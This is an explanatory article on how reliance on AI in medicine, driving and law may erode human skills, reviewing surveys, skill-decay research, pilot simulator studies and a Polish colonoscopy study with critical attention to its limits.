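# Dependence on AI in medicine, driving and law, and the loss of human skills

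## What does it mean to depend on an AI system, and what counts as losing a skill?

A person or institution depends on an AI system when they can no longer do a task to the required standard without it. The question of dependence arises wherever software takes over work that people once had to train for, and in medicine, driving and law this has happened enough to be studied. Doctors read scans with software that marks suspicious spots, drivers let the car steer, and lawyers use programs to sort documents and draft briefs. In each field, a licensed person has traditionally been responsible for the result, on the assumption that they could do the work alone or at least tell good work from bad.

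Concern about losing skills to technology is older than AI. Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, notes that satellite navigation has eroded people's ability to find their way, and describes a 2018 study of accountants who had worked for more than a decade with an automated accounting system that contained no AI. When they lost the system, they found they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. Tapani Rinta-Kahila, the information-systems researcher behind the study, thinks generative AI goes further than earlier tools because it automates thinking and interpretation.

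### What the systems do

Medical AI works mostly on images and text. Computer-aided detection marks suspicious spots on a mammogram, or on the live video of a colonoscopy while the doctor steers the scope. Large language models (LLMs), which are AI models trained on text, can answer questions, summarise research, write up visits and suggest diagnoses. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (Greengrass, 2026) cites experiments in which an LLM outperformed physicians on several tests of diagnosis and case management, including one built on emergency-department cases. Doctors' everyday use of AI is more modest. When the American Medical Association (AMA), a professional body for US doctors, asked physicians in early 2026 which of 17 AI uses they had brought into their practice, 39% named summaries of research and standards of care, 30% named discharge instructions, care plans or progress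 notes, and only 17% named help with diagnosis (AMA, *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, 2026). A doctor who stops writing discharge letters risks losing a different skill from one who stops forming diagnoses, so which tasks doctors give to AI matters as much as how much they use it.

The engineering body SAE International defines six levels of automation for cars, and the most important division here is between Levels 2 and 3.

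| Level | What the car does | What the human must do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns, or brakes in an emergency | Drive |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Do the rest and watch the road |
| 2 (partial automation) | Steers and controls speed | Watch the road throughout and step in unprompted |
| 3 (conditional automation) | Drives itself in set conditions | Take over when the car signals |
| 4 | Drives itself in set conditions and stops safely if it cannot go on | Nothing, within those conditions |
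| 5 | Drives itself anywhere a person could | Nothing |

Tesla's Autopilot and General Motors' Super Cruise are Level 2 systems, and most large carmakers now sell something similar. Far fewer models offer Level 3, which works only on certain roads. At this level the driver may look away, and the critical moment comes when the car signals the driver to resume control, which is called a takeover request. Robotaxis such as Waymo's, which carry paying passengers in several American cities with nobody at the wheel, are Level 4. Sales figures are a poor guide to how these systems affect drivers, because one owner can leave a Level 2 system switched off for years while another uses it on every commute.

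Lawyers use two main kinds of AI. Technology-assisted review learns from examples that lawyers have marked, then sorts the documents in a lawsuit by likely relevance. A US federal judge approved its use as early as 2012. LLMs came later and spread faster because they need no set-up for each case. A lawyer can ask one for precedents, a summary of a contract or a first draft of a brief. Review software takes over reading that large teams of junior lawyers used to do, and an LLM can also take over part of the work of building an argument.

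### Use, dependence and lost skill

A person can use a system every day without depending on it. A doctor whose software writes up each visit may still write a good note when the software is down. *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026) quotes Eric Poon, chief health information officer at Duke Health, who said at a conference that "When the AI is not there, everybody is uncomfortable". Discomfort hints at dependence but does not prove it, since people can dislike working without a tool and still do the work well. The only way to find out whether people depend on a system is to take it away and see how well they work.

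People can also become dependent without losing a skill. A robotaxi passenger who never learned to drive depends on the car completely. And if a hospital raises its standard because doctors with AI find more tumours, a doctor whose skill has not changed in ten years may now fall short without AI. Dependence is also not always harmful. Nabil Chehade, a surgeon quoted by Tanner, once worried that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open an abdomen when something went wrong. Chehade says that fifteen or twenty years later, they mostly do not need to.

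Deskilling is the decline of a person's skill because they practise it less or differently. A lawyer has deskilled if they could once build a search through case law but no longer can after some years of asking an LLM. The word also has an older meaning, a reduction in the skill that a task requires, which El Tarhouny and Farghaly (2026) put first in *Deskilling dilemma*. A job may come to require less skill without the person doing it losing any, at least for a time.

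Beginners may never acquire a skill because the system does the work they would otherwise practise on, a problem called never-skilling. BMJ's *Don't let AI steal your first thought* (2026) compares it to learning to drive with the autopilot always on, so that the learner's first real attempt comes on the day it switches off. Natali, Marconi and colleagues (2025), in *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine*, use the term "upskilling inhibition" for much the same thing. Researchers cannot detect never-skilling by comparing a person's skill before and after using the system, because a beginner had not yet acquired the skill. They have to compare beginners who trained with the system against beginners who trained without it.

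Mis-skilling means learning a wrong habit or belief from a system's errors. For example, a trainee radiologist whose software keeps flagging harmless skin folds as possible tumours could come to see tumours in them too. This may be the hardest kind of skill loss to notice in daily work, because the trainee and the software agree.

Germenis (2026) argues in *Ontological deskilling* that a doctor can keep a skill intact but it may no longer fit the work, because medicine has redefined the diseases themselves. Precision medicine regroups patients by molecular markers and computed risk, so a doctor who learned to recognise the older categories may struggle with the new ones. Germenis calls this deskilling too. The difficulty is real, but it is a borderline case of deskilling. Practising without the AI would not fix it, and a test with the AI switched off might not reveal it.

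### Watching the machine

As AI systems take over more tasks, people are left to check the results, and they can fail at this even when they still have the underlying skill. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output over other evidence, including one's own judgment. Greengrass distinguishes errors of omission, where a doctor misses a problem because no alert appeared, from errors of commission, where a doctor drops a correct judgment in favor of wrong advice.

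Complacency is watching a system less closely because it usually works. A driver who starts reading messages after the car has kept its lane faultlessly for three months is complacent, but may still be an excellent driver. Complacency differs from cognitive offloading, which is letting a tool do mental work that a person would otherwise do, such as using a calculator for arithmetic. Greengrass worries about a further step, in which the clinician also stops judging whether the tool's answer is good enough and whether it applies to the patient.

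Oversight capacity is the ability of a person or an institution to notice, understand and correct a system's errors. A law partner has this capacity if they can see that a drafted brief cites a real case for something the court never held, and have time to fix it before the filing deadline. Time matters as much as knowledge. Greengrass makes a similar point about doctors, who may have little chance during an urgent procedure to question a recommendation before acting on it. Institutions need something more, such as a way for a doctor who finds an error to alert the others. In a March 2026 survey of US clinicians by the polling firm Ipsos, published as Wolters Kluwer's *2026 Future Ready Healthcare Survey Report* (2026), 73% were at least somewhat confident they could tell whether an AI answer was clinically valid without looking it up, but only 27% knew of a published policy on generative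 AI where they worked.

### Three reasons why performance might drop

The natural way to look for deskilling is to measure unassisted performance, meaning how well a person does the task with the AI switched off, before the system arrives and again some time after. Suppose a radiologist found 90 of every 100 cancers before the hospital bought detection software, and a year later finds 82 with the software off. The drop looks like a lost skill, but it could have any of three explanations.

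The radiologist may have lost ability, becoming worse at spotting faint shadows in a way that trying harder will not fix. A test for this would use the same standard cases, or equally hard ones, before and after a period of using AI, in quiet conditions and with good reason to do well. If the radiologist still does worse under these conditions, and improves only with renewed practice, that is a loss of ability.

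The radiologist may instead be putting in less effort, having grown used to AI assistance. Researchers in Poland gave a similar explanation for their finding that experienced doctors detected fewer growths in colonoscopies without AI after their clinics had introduced it. Lenharo quotes their view that continuous exposure can leave clinicians "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they decide unaided. An experimenter could test for reduced effort by keeping the cases the same and raising the stakes, for instance by announcing that a colleague will re-read every scan. If the radiologist's score recovers within the session, the radiologist still had the ability.

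The third possibility is that the working conditions changed, not the radiologist. The software may be off on the busiest days, or doctors may send the more worrying patients to the rooms that have it. Greengrass points out that the same clinician reasons better or worse depending on workload, fatigue and how unusual the case is. A study can account for this by comparing radiologists who received the software with colleagues who never did, over the same months, and assigning patients to the two groups at random.

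The distinction matters for what a hospital should do next, though it makes no difference to a patient whose cancer was missed. The hospital would need to change the rota if that caused the error, but hold practice sessions if doctors had become worse at spotting cancers. The boundaries can also be unclear. Greengrass gives the example of a doctor who is used to step-by-step prompts from an AI and, without them, still reasons one step at a time instead of planning ahead. Whether the doctor has lost an ability or formed a bad habit would depend on how quickly a reminder corrects the problem.

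Good results while using AI don't show whether people depend on it or have lost a skill. People can perform well because "they're basically borrowing skills from the AI", as Kevin Crowston, an information scientist at Syracuse University, told Lenharo. According to Greengrass, research on learning supports this point, because conditions that make a task harder to learn can also make the learning last, and assistance may remove those conditions.

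### How many clinicians use AI, and how many are worried

The most quoted adoption figure comes from the AMA press release *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*, which reports that 81% of physicians use AI in their practices, up from 38% in 2023. The full survey report labels the 81% "awareness or use" and includes in it 72% who had at least one AI application in their practice and 9% who were unsure which ones their practice offered. The fairest comparison is therefore from 38% to 72%, which is still nearly a doubling in three years.

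Use has probably grown since. Vaidya (2026) reported on 12 November, in *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows*, that more than half of US physicians now use AI daily, according to a survey by Doximity, a professional network for doctors. Use seems lower worldwide. The publisher Elsevier polled clinicians in 118 countries last winter and found that 57% of physicians and 41% of nurses were using AI, according to TechTarget's *Less than half of nurses are using AI, despite interest*.

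Estimates of how many American nurses use AI at work vary widely. Incredible Health's *2026 State of Nursing Report* (2026) found that 44% did, up from 15% a year earlier, while in the Wolters Kluwer survey 82% used generative AI at work at least a few times a year. The surveys' different samples and definitions of "use" could explain much of the gap. Adoption is rising quickly, but no single percentage is very reliable.

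The Wolters Kluwer survey is also the source of the widely repeated claim that 70% of nurses and 77% of physicians are worried about losing their skills. The published question was broader than that. It asked how concerned people were about "deskilling", without specifying whose. Over four days, Ipsos questioned 152 nurses and 203 doctors, samples small enough that the difference between the two professions could easily be due to chance. Wolters Kluwer sells clinical reference software and has a commercial interest in how clinicians see rival AI tools.

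Physicians' concern about skill loss depends on whose skills they are asked about. In the AMA survey, 70% were somewhat or very concerned that AI would cause today's students and residents to lose skills, about 40% were as concerned about their colleagues, and 28% about themselves. (The AMA's headline figure of 88% concerned about skill loss includes those who were "mildly" concerned.) Trainees may be more at risk than practising physicians, but physicians' colleagues cannot on average be more at risk than the physicians themselves, because they are each other's colleagues. Some physicians must therefore be misjudging either their own risk or their colleagues', and the survey doesn't show which.

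These surveys measured how clinicians feel about skill loss. They can't show how much has happened, because no one was tested on reading a scan or working through a diagnosis without AI. Until recently, much of the research literature had the same limitation. Natali and colleagues searched systematically for articles on AI and deskilling in medicine and ended up with 22, of which six were interview studies of people's attitudes and 16 were reviews, essays and opinion pieces.

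## Why would handing a task to a machine weaken the person who used to do it?

The argument that automation weakens people's skills is older than the AI systems that doctors and lawyers now use. As computers took over control of chemical plants and power stations, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that the people who stayed in the control room would have a harder job and less practice for it. She reported no experiment of her own, but researchers have since examined parts of her argument with pilots, accountants and people using chatbots.

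Someone who hands a task to a machine practises it less and gets less feedback on their own mistakes. They may also try less hard because help is available, and spend their time monitoring the machine instead of doing the task. These effects often occur together, and few studies separate them cleanly.

### Bainbridge's argument

A designer who thinks people are slow and unreliable will automate as much as possible. The operator keeps the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, whether or not people are good at them. In practice, those tasks are watching the machine and taking over when something goes wrong.

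Taking over from an automatic system requires skill at the controls. When an experienced operator moves a process to a new level, such as a higher temperature, they make a few well-timed adjustments and the process settles. A beginner overshoots, corrects too much and sends it swinging around the target. Physical skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has only watched for some years may control the process like a beginner. They will also probably be taking over because something unusual has happened, when the job requires more skill than on an ordinary day.

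The operator also has to work out what has gone wrong. Bainbridge pointed out that people recall knowledge more easily if they use it often, and that they learn how a plant behaves only by controlling it and seeing the result. Classroom lessons are a poor substitute for that practice. Operators who ran plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone who responds to a sudden alarm has to act without knowing this.

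Bainbridge expected the problem to grow. The first people to supervise automated plants had once run them by hand, and the plants relied on skills that the next generation would have no chance to build. Her "final irony" was that the systems that fail least may need the most spending on training, because their operators get almost no practice in their ordinary work.

The argument is strongest where a machine does the whole job until it fails, and then leaves people little time to respond. It applies less well to a radiologist who still looks at every scan alongside the software, or to a lawyer who can spend an afternoon checking a doubtful brief. It also assumes that people can handle the cases the machine can't. Bainbridge thought people would always have a substantial role, partly because the public would not accept high-risk systems without them. Robotaxis, which carry passengers without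 a driver, already cast doubt on that assumption.

### How fast do unused skills fade?

Psychologists have long measured the effect of disuse on skill by teaching people a task, keeping them away from it and testing them again. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) pooled 189 such results from 53 articles. Across all the gaps in practice, scores fell by an average of 0.95 standard deviations, which put the typical person below about 83% of the original scores.

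For gaps of more than a year, the paper's headline figure is a fall of 1.4 standard deviations, but its detailed results give about 1.3, and the figure is based on only three results. The paper also says people performed at less than 92% of their earlier level, which is misleading. A fall of 1.4 means that the average person's score was lower than about 92% of the original scores. It doesn't measure how much of the skill they kept.

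How skill declines over time is also uncertain. Half of the results in the main analysis came from gaps of one to seven days, where the average loss was about 1.0, yet gaps of one to three months showed a smaller loss of 0.65. Much of this difference is probably because the studies tested different tasks at different gaps. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a much larger analysis of skills with a physical component, notes that the earlier reviews used a modest number of studies, most with short gaps.

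Arthur and colleagues found that people lost more skill at mental tasks (1.15) than at physical ones (0.75). Another pooled analysis, *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, also linked greater loss to higher mental demands and longer periods without use, although complex tasks as a group showed only modest decay.

These numbers are hard to apply to a hospital or a law firm. Laboratory studies produced 88% of the 1998 results, and people in them had typically just learned the task, while a consultant radiologist may have twenty years of practice. Arthur and colleagues did not focus on perceptual skills, such as telling similar-looking things apart, which are central to reading scans. The participants had also stopped doing the task altogether, whereas most people who work with AI have given up only part of theirs.

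Airline pilots are a closer match. They fly constantly, but the autopilot does much of the handling and a flight computer does most of the navigation. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 working Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator and took the aids away in stages. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 hours of flying, most of it in automated aircraft.

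The pilots' hand-flying had held up fairly well. During the arrival, switching off the aids made no statistically significant difference to how well they held course, speed and altitude, though only two of the 16 said they ever practised with all the aids off. They had more trouble in the hectic phase of breaking off a landing and climbing away, where they missed 12 of 32 speed targets in one of the two hand-flying set-ups.

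The pilots did worse at the mental work. The researchers asked them to navigate by radio beacons without the flight computer, a method they had all learned but no longer practised. Only one of the 16 completed the arrival, approach and climb away without a significant error. Seven misplaced the point where they should have abandoned the landing, and three descended below the published minimum altitude. In another test, the researchers secretly disabled the warning system and made the pilot's altimeter give false readings. All 16 pilots said something was wrong, but 12 followed the faulty altimeter until they were more than 300 feet off their assigned altitude.

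Casner and colleagues tested each pilot once, with no earlier score for comparison, so they could not show that the pilots had ever been better. In a classic experiment they describe, researchers trained pilots to proficiency, stopped them flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots had kept their hand-eye skills but had become significantly worse at recalling procedures and keeping track of the aircraft's position. Together, the two studies make it likely that pilots lose the mental skills of flying faster than the manual ones. If the same is true of surgeons, a hospital should worry less about their hands than about their judgment of what to do next. Lawyers would have little protection against losing their skills, because their work is nearly all mental.

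### From doing to watching

A pilot with the autopilot on still has to check that the aircraft is doing the right thing. Bainbridge doubted that people could do this kind of job well, citing experiments showing that even a highly motivated person cannot watch for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Having operators keep a written log does not solve this, because people can copy down numbers without taking them in. A deeper difficulty arises when a plant installs a computer because it makes better and faster decisions than the operator. The operator then cannot check each decision as the computer makes it, and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

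To measure attention, Casner and colleagues asked the pilots roughly every two minutes what they were thinking about. The pilots were thinking about something unrelated to the flight 20% of the time when the autopilot was flying, compared with about 7% when they flew by hand with the aids off. Drivers whose cars steer for them are similarly prone to mind-wandering.

A pilot whose attention wanders could lose some skill as well as some awareness. Airlines expect pilots to follow along with the flight computer, roughly redoing its calculations and comparing its course with the chart. Pilots who do this practice navigation even while the computer is navigating. In the simulator, pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors without the computer (a correlation of 0.56). Mind wandering correlated more strongly (0.76) with the number of stall warnings a pilot set off while dealing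 with a false airspeed reading.

This fits the idea that attentive watching preserves a skill, but a study of 16 pilots is too small to establish it. Some of the pilots may concentrate less well than others whether or not they are using automation. To settle the question, researchers would have to assign some pilots to follow the computer closely for months, then compare their unassisted performance with that of colleagues who did not.

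### Mistakes that nobody points out

People learn from their errors only if they find out about them. A system that prevents errors, or corrects them before anyone complains, removes some of this feedback.

Something like this happened to the accountants whose forgotten routines Lenharo described. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) is a study of a Finnish firm that used specialised software to calculate how quickly its clients' buildings, machines and vehicles lost value. Finnish rules treat this loss differently in a company's accounts and in its tax return. The software did both calculations and filled in the tax forms. In 2015, the firm replaced it with a general accounting system, so the accountants had to do these calculations largely by hand.

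The story is a little weaker than it usually sounds. The 2018 paper says the firm had used the software for over a decade, but *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023), a longer study of the same firm with 25 interviews, says seven years. Only three of the people interviewed for the earlier paper, a manager and two accountants, had worked with both systems. One of the accountants had never done this work by hand before the software arrived, so her case is never-skilling, not deskilling like her colleague's.

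The interviews are still the best description of how office workers stop getting feedback on their work. Before the software, the tax authorities often asked about unclear reports, and accountants routinely answered their questions. The software's reports were so clear that the questions nearly stopped. When one did come, an accountant could paste in an explanation the software had already prepared. The accountants began sending reports without checking them and paid less attention to training on new tax rules. They rarely opened the feature that explained the software's calculations.

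After the switch, the accountants left out an adjustment that the old software had made automatically, because they did not know it was necessary. Some months later, clients and the tax agency began asking why the balance sheets did not match, and the firm had to call in consultants from the old software's maker.

*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* describes a loop behind these events. Relying on the software makes the work lighter, and good results make people complacent. They check less and forget more of what they knew, which makes unaided work harder and the software more attractive. Managers go through a similar loop, as good results lead them to stop insisting on training. This explanation is plausible for this firm, but the researchers based it largely on what people recalled after the trouble had started, and nobody tested the accountants' skills. Some of the distress surely came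 from a heavier workload. The loop was also reversible, and the accountants' skills were clearly recovering by mid-2017 through self-study, taking apart old spreadsheets and compulsory courses.

### Less effort when help is at hand

People can start making less effort much sooner than they forget a skill. For *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,222 people online for three randomised experiments and analysed the results of 1,058. In the first, participants worked through 15 fraction problems. One group could use a chatbot (GPT-5) for the first 12. It was preloaded with the solutions, so typing "answer?" was enough to get one. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning, and both groups did the same last three problems alone. The second experiment repeated this with changes to the design, and the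 third used reading comprehension.

| Final problems, without AI | Correct: had used AI | Correct: never had AI | Skipped: had used AI | Skipped: never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first row probably overstates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and a weak participant with the chatbot could avoid exclusion by copying its answers. The second experiment instead used a short test without AI at the start, and the gap in correct answers fell from 17 points to 6. The difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

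Lost ability is an unlikely explanation, because people don't forget how to subtract fractions in fifteen minutes. Liu and colleagues think that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, which makes working alone feel more laborious. They treat skipping as a sign of giving up, since wrong answers carried no penalty, but people also have a reason to skip a problem if they can't solve it. The group without AI was also better warmed up, having just practised on similar problems and seen the correct solution after each mistake.

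How people used the chatbot seems to have mattered. In the second experiment, 61% of those who had it said they used it mainly to get answers, and this group solved 65% of the final problems. Those who used it for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the group that never had it. Participants chose how to use the chatbot, so those who used it for answers may have cared less from the start, although all the groups had done about equally well on the opening test.

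Participants' pay did not depend on getting the answers right, so they had much less reason to try than a doctor with a patient in the room. Liu and colleagues also tested people immediately after removing the help, so the effect could have worn off within hours. The trial is good evidence that people do worse just after they lose help. It can't show what years of help do to an expert, or how AI affects people who are learning something new. Researchers at Anthropic have tested the effect on learning with programmers.

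### Why people may not notice

Someone who gives up the piano knows they will be rusty when they play again. Macnamara, Berber and colleagues (2024), in *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development*, argue that people who work with AI get no such warning, because they never stop doing the task. A surgeon who operates every week with an AI assistant may take good results as proof of their own skill, without asking how well they would have found their way around the patient's anatomy alone. Learners could make the same mistake, and Macnamara and colleagues think they may also overestimate how well they understand the task.

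Their paper is theoretical, and they said at the time that they knew of no research on how AI assistants affect users' skills. They expect AI to cause more decay than older automation because it takes over judgment as well as routine steps, and mental skills seem to fade faster. That inference is reasonable but needs its own evidence. Their claim about awareness fits what happened at the Finnish firm, where a team leader recalled that "all was well as long as we had" the software. It might also be one reason physicians in the AMA survey worried less about their own skills than about their colleagues'.

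Pilots have some protection against losing their skills, because simulator sessions can show them how they fly without automated aids, and the US aviation regulator advises them to fly by hand periodically. A doctor whose software is always on may have no similar chance to see how they work without it.

### A simple model of practice and forgetting

A small model can show how practice and forgetting might balance out over time. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers. Let S be a person's skill, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete mastery). In each period, the person forgets a share d of their skill. They also gain skill by working unassisted, and the gain depends on the share of the work they do that way (p), on how quickly practice builds skill (g) and on how much they still have to learn (1 − S):

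new S = S − dS + gp(1 − S)

Skill stops changing when forgetting and learning cancel out, so that dS = gp(1 − S). Solving for S gives the level at which skill settles:

S = gp / (gp + d)

With g = 0.1 and d = 0.02, the results are as follows.

| Share of work done unassisted (p) | Skill settles at | Periods to cover half the distance to that level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.83 | about 5 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | about 10 |
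| 0.2 | 0.50 | about 17 |
| 0.05 | 0.20 | about 27 |

Skill here settles only 0.12 lower when an expert hands over the first half of the work. Cutting the share they do unassisted from half to a twentieth lowers it by another 0.51. The decline is also slow. An expert at 0.83 who suddenly does only a fifth of the work unassisted drops to about 0.82 in the first period, a change too small to notice. If the expert later goes back to doing everything unassisted, they regain half the lost skill in about five periods, much faster than they lost it.

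The model leaves out a good deal. In the model, only unassisted work builds skill, but a doctor can also learn from the AI, for instance when it marks a growth they had overlooked. People often relearn a skill faster than they first learned it, yet the model gives a returning expert no advantage over a newcomer at the same level. It also uses a single rate of forgetting, though the pilots' hand-flying seems to have lasted much better than their navigation. The value of p is also hard to determine when a radiologist and software look at the same scan together.

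The biggest simplification may be treating all unassisted work as equally good practice. A doctor who gives the routine cases to AI and keeps the difficult ones has a low p but might still learn a lot from each case. Bainbridge, however, feared that people who no longer do the easy parts of a job will find the difficult parts harder.

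## Do experienced doctors get worse when the AI is taken away?

Most of the evidence on this question comes from colonoscopy. A study of four Polish clinics found that experienced doctors did clearly worse without AI after they had started using it on other days. Later studies from Japan and Norway found no such decline.

In a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a flexible camera to the far end of the large bowel, then draws it back slowly while inspecting the lining. The doctor is mainly looking for adenomas, removable growths that can become cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate (ADR) is the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later, so clinics use the rate as a measure of quality. But the rate also depends on the patients, because a doctor who sees older people will find more adenomas without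 being more skilled.

### The Polish study

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) made use of an existing randomised trial of AI in cancer screening, for which the four centres had installed computer-aided detection software in late 2021. From then on, the software came on automatically on some dates and stayed off on others, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. The 19 doctors in the study had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 27.6 years of experience.

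The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the about three months before the software was installed with those done in the three months after, on days when the AI was switched off. They left out each centre's first 100 colonoscopies after installation to give the doctors time to get used to the software. The patients had come for diagnosis or follow-up, not through the national screening programme.

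Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found an adenoma in 226 of 795 colonoscopies (28.4%). In colonoscopies done without the AI after its introduction, they found one in 145 of 648 (22.4%), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for differences between doctors and for patients' age, sex and symptoms, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower (odds ratio 0.69, interval 0.53 to 0.89). Only four of the doctors improved, although most had done too few procedures for their individual rates to be reliable.

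On days when the AI was on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients (186 of 734). This was slightly lower than their rate without the software a few months earlier, though this difference could be due to chance.

The adenomas they missed were probably not the most dangerous ones. The doctors found about six advanced adenomas, those most likely to turn into cancer, per 100 colonoscopies both before and after the software arrived. They found cancer in six patients before and eight after. These numbers are too small to rule out that the doctors got somewhat worse at detecting serious disease.

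The study tested for deskilling by comparing patients from autumn 2021 with patients from early 2022, without randomisation. It is easy to mistake for a randomised trial of deskilling because the trial did randomise dates to AI-on or AI-off, but only after the software was in place. The study also had no comparison group of similar clinics that went without AI over the same months. *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), an editorial in the journal *Endoscopy*, wrongly describes the Polish decline as greatest among less experienced doctors, although the study included no inexperienced doctors.

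### What else changed that winter?

On 1 January 2022, a few weeks after the software arrived, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme. The centres used the freed capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of diagnostic colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* (2025) that the heavier workload could have left doctors tired or short of time.

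They may not have been busier, though, since the extra patients could have taken the places of people who would have come for screening. The more serious worry is that patients from the waiting list had fewer adenomas to find. The four centres also contributed 197, 198, 199 and 201 colonoscopies to the first period, an even split that the article does not explain. If the researchers stopped counting at about 200 per centre, part of the apparent jump in workload would be an artefact of that limit.

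The share of men among the patients rose from 38% to 45%, which should have raised detection because men have more adenomas. But the median age fell from 62 to 59, which should have lowered it, since doctors found adenomas in 36% of patients aged 60 or over and 15% of younger ones. Adjusting for these differences barely changed the result, so patient mix could explain the fall only through something the researchers did not capture. That is possible, because they adjusted for age only by dividing patients at 60, and they did not know why the colonoscopy had been ordered for 37% of patients. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a commentary for the American College of Gastroenterology, thinks some distortion of this kind is likely to remain.

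Detection fell in all four centres, but by very different amounts. The figures for the second period can be calculated from the totals Budzyń and colleagues published.

| Centre | ADR before AI arrived | ADR after, with AI off | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% | −8.4 |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% | −0.8 |
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% | −12.1 |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% | −3.8 |

The two centres that started highest fell furthest. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, where a more ordinary quarter tends to follow an unusually good one. That may well explain why Centre 3 lost so much more than Centre 2. It explains the overall fall less well, because nobody chose the four centres for their good results that autumn, and the confidence interval already allows for chance variation.

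The researchers also had no record of withdrawal time, which is how long the doctor spent drawing the camera back. Doctors who look for longer tend to find more. Withdrawal times would have shown whether the doctors had started to hurry, but not why. They might have hurried because of a fuller schedule or a habit of relying on the software.

Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the ADR by about 8 points. In Poland, however, the doctors' ADR with AI was 3 points lower than it had been without AI in the autumn. Something seems to have lowered detection both with and without AI. The doctors could have become less attentive in general, with the software making up for only part of the loss, but a change in the patients or the working conditions would be a simpler explanation. Although the measured rate fell, at least some of the decline probably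 had nothing to do with the doctors' skill.

### Lost ability or less effort?

If AI did cause part of the decline, disuse may not be the reason, because these doctors had hardly stopped practising without it. They did 648 diagnostic colonoscopies without AI in the second period, compared with 795 in the first. The end of screening would have cut their unassisted practice further, but only from January. Osmani doubted that a doctor with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought a change of habits was possible. Budzyń and colleagues also favour motivation and attention as an explanation.

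Laboratory work offers some support for this. In *The influence of computer-aided polyp detection systems on reaction time*, Troya, Fitting and colleagues (2022) tracked the eyes of 21 people with varying experience of colonoscopy as they looked for growths in 29 video clips. Everyone watched the clips both with and without markings from detection software. The software spotted growths faster than the people did, but it did not make them any faster. With the markings on, their eyes travelled a shorter distance across the screen, and they more often mistook normal tissue for a growth.

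Budzyń and colleagues also cite a mammography experiment, *Is there a safety-net effect with computer-aided detection?* (Du-Crow, Astley and Hulleman, 2020), as evidence that people detect less when they expect AI support. A safety-net effect would mean that people search an image less carefully because they expect software to check it. Budzyń and colleagues caution that early laboratory findings like these need confirmation in real clinics.

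Both experiments studied what people do when help is available or coming, but the doctors in Poland knew the software was off. A lazier way of searching could explain their decline only if it carried over from days with AI to days without it. That is plausible when the two kinds of day alternate within the same week, but Troya and colleagues did not test it.

Two letters to the journal drew different lessons from the Polish result. In one, the gastroenterologists Levartovsky and Kopylov (2025) argued that doctors who use the software wait for its markings instead of searching the bowel systematically. They worried most about sessile serrated lesions, growths that look quite different from ordinary adenomas and that the software has not helped doctors find. Budzyń and colleagues had left these lesions out of their count, as most studies of the ADR do, but agreed in their reply that any loss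 of skill might be larger for them, because finding them takes more mental effort.

In the other letter, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) gave a more hopeful interpretation, which they called "skill reallocation". A doctor who can count on the software to spot growths may focus less on spotting them and more on exposing hidden parts of the bowel or deciding what to do about a growth. They thought this was safe as long as hospitals made sure doctors could still cope without the software. The Polish data give this idea little support. If the doctors had shifted their attention to something more valuable, they might have found more advanced adenomas, but the number did not change. However, the study did not measure the other benefits that van de Sande and colleagues had in mind.

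In the reply, Budzyń and colleagues described their work as "hypothesis-generating" and said researchers still had to determine whether the effect was real. News coverage has often been less careful. Lenharo's article introduces the study as showing "how quickly AI tools can erode human abilities", but also quotes Yuichi Mori, one of the study's researchers, as saying more studies are needed.

### Could weaker control groups make AI look better?

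If working with AI does make doctors worse without it, many trials of the software may overstate its benefit. In a typical trial, the same doctors examine some patients with AI and others without, and the researchers treat the unassisted results as normal practice. But exposure to AI might have lowered those results, in which case part of the measured benefit would only offset a decline that the software helped to cause.

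In the Polish study, for example, a researcher who looked only at the second period would see detection rise from 22.4% without AI to 25.3% with it, a gain of about 3 points. But the 25.3% is about 3 points lower than the autumn's 28.4%. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that this could explain part of the benefit reported in earlier trials. Zhou replies that nobody can tell without checking in each trial whether the doctors in the control group had been using AI.

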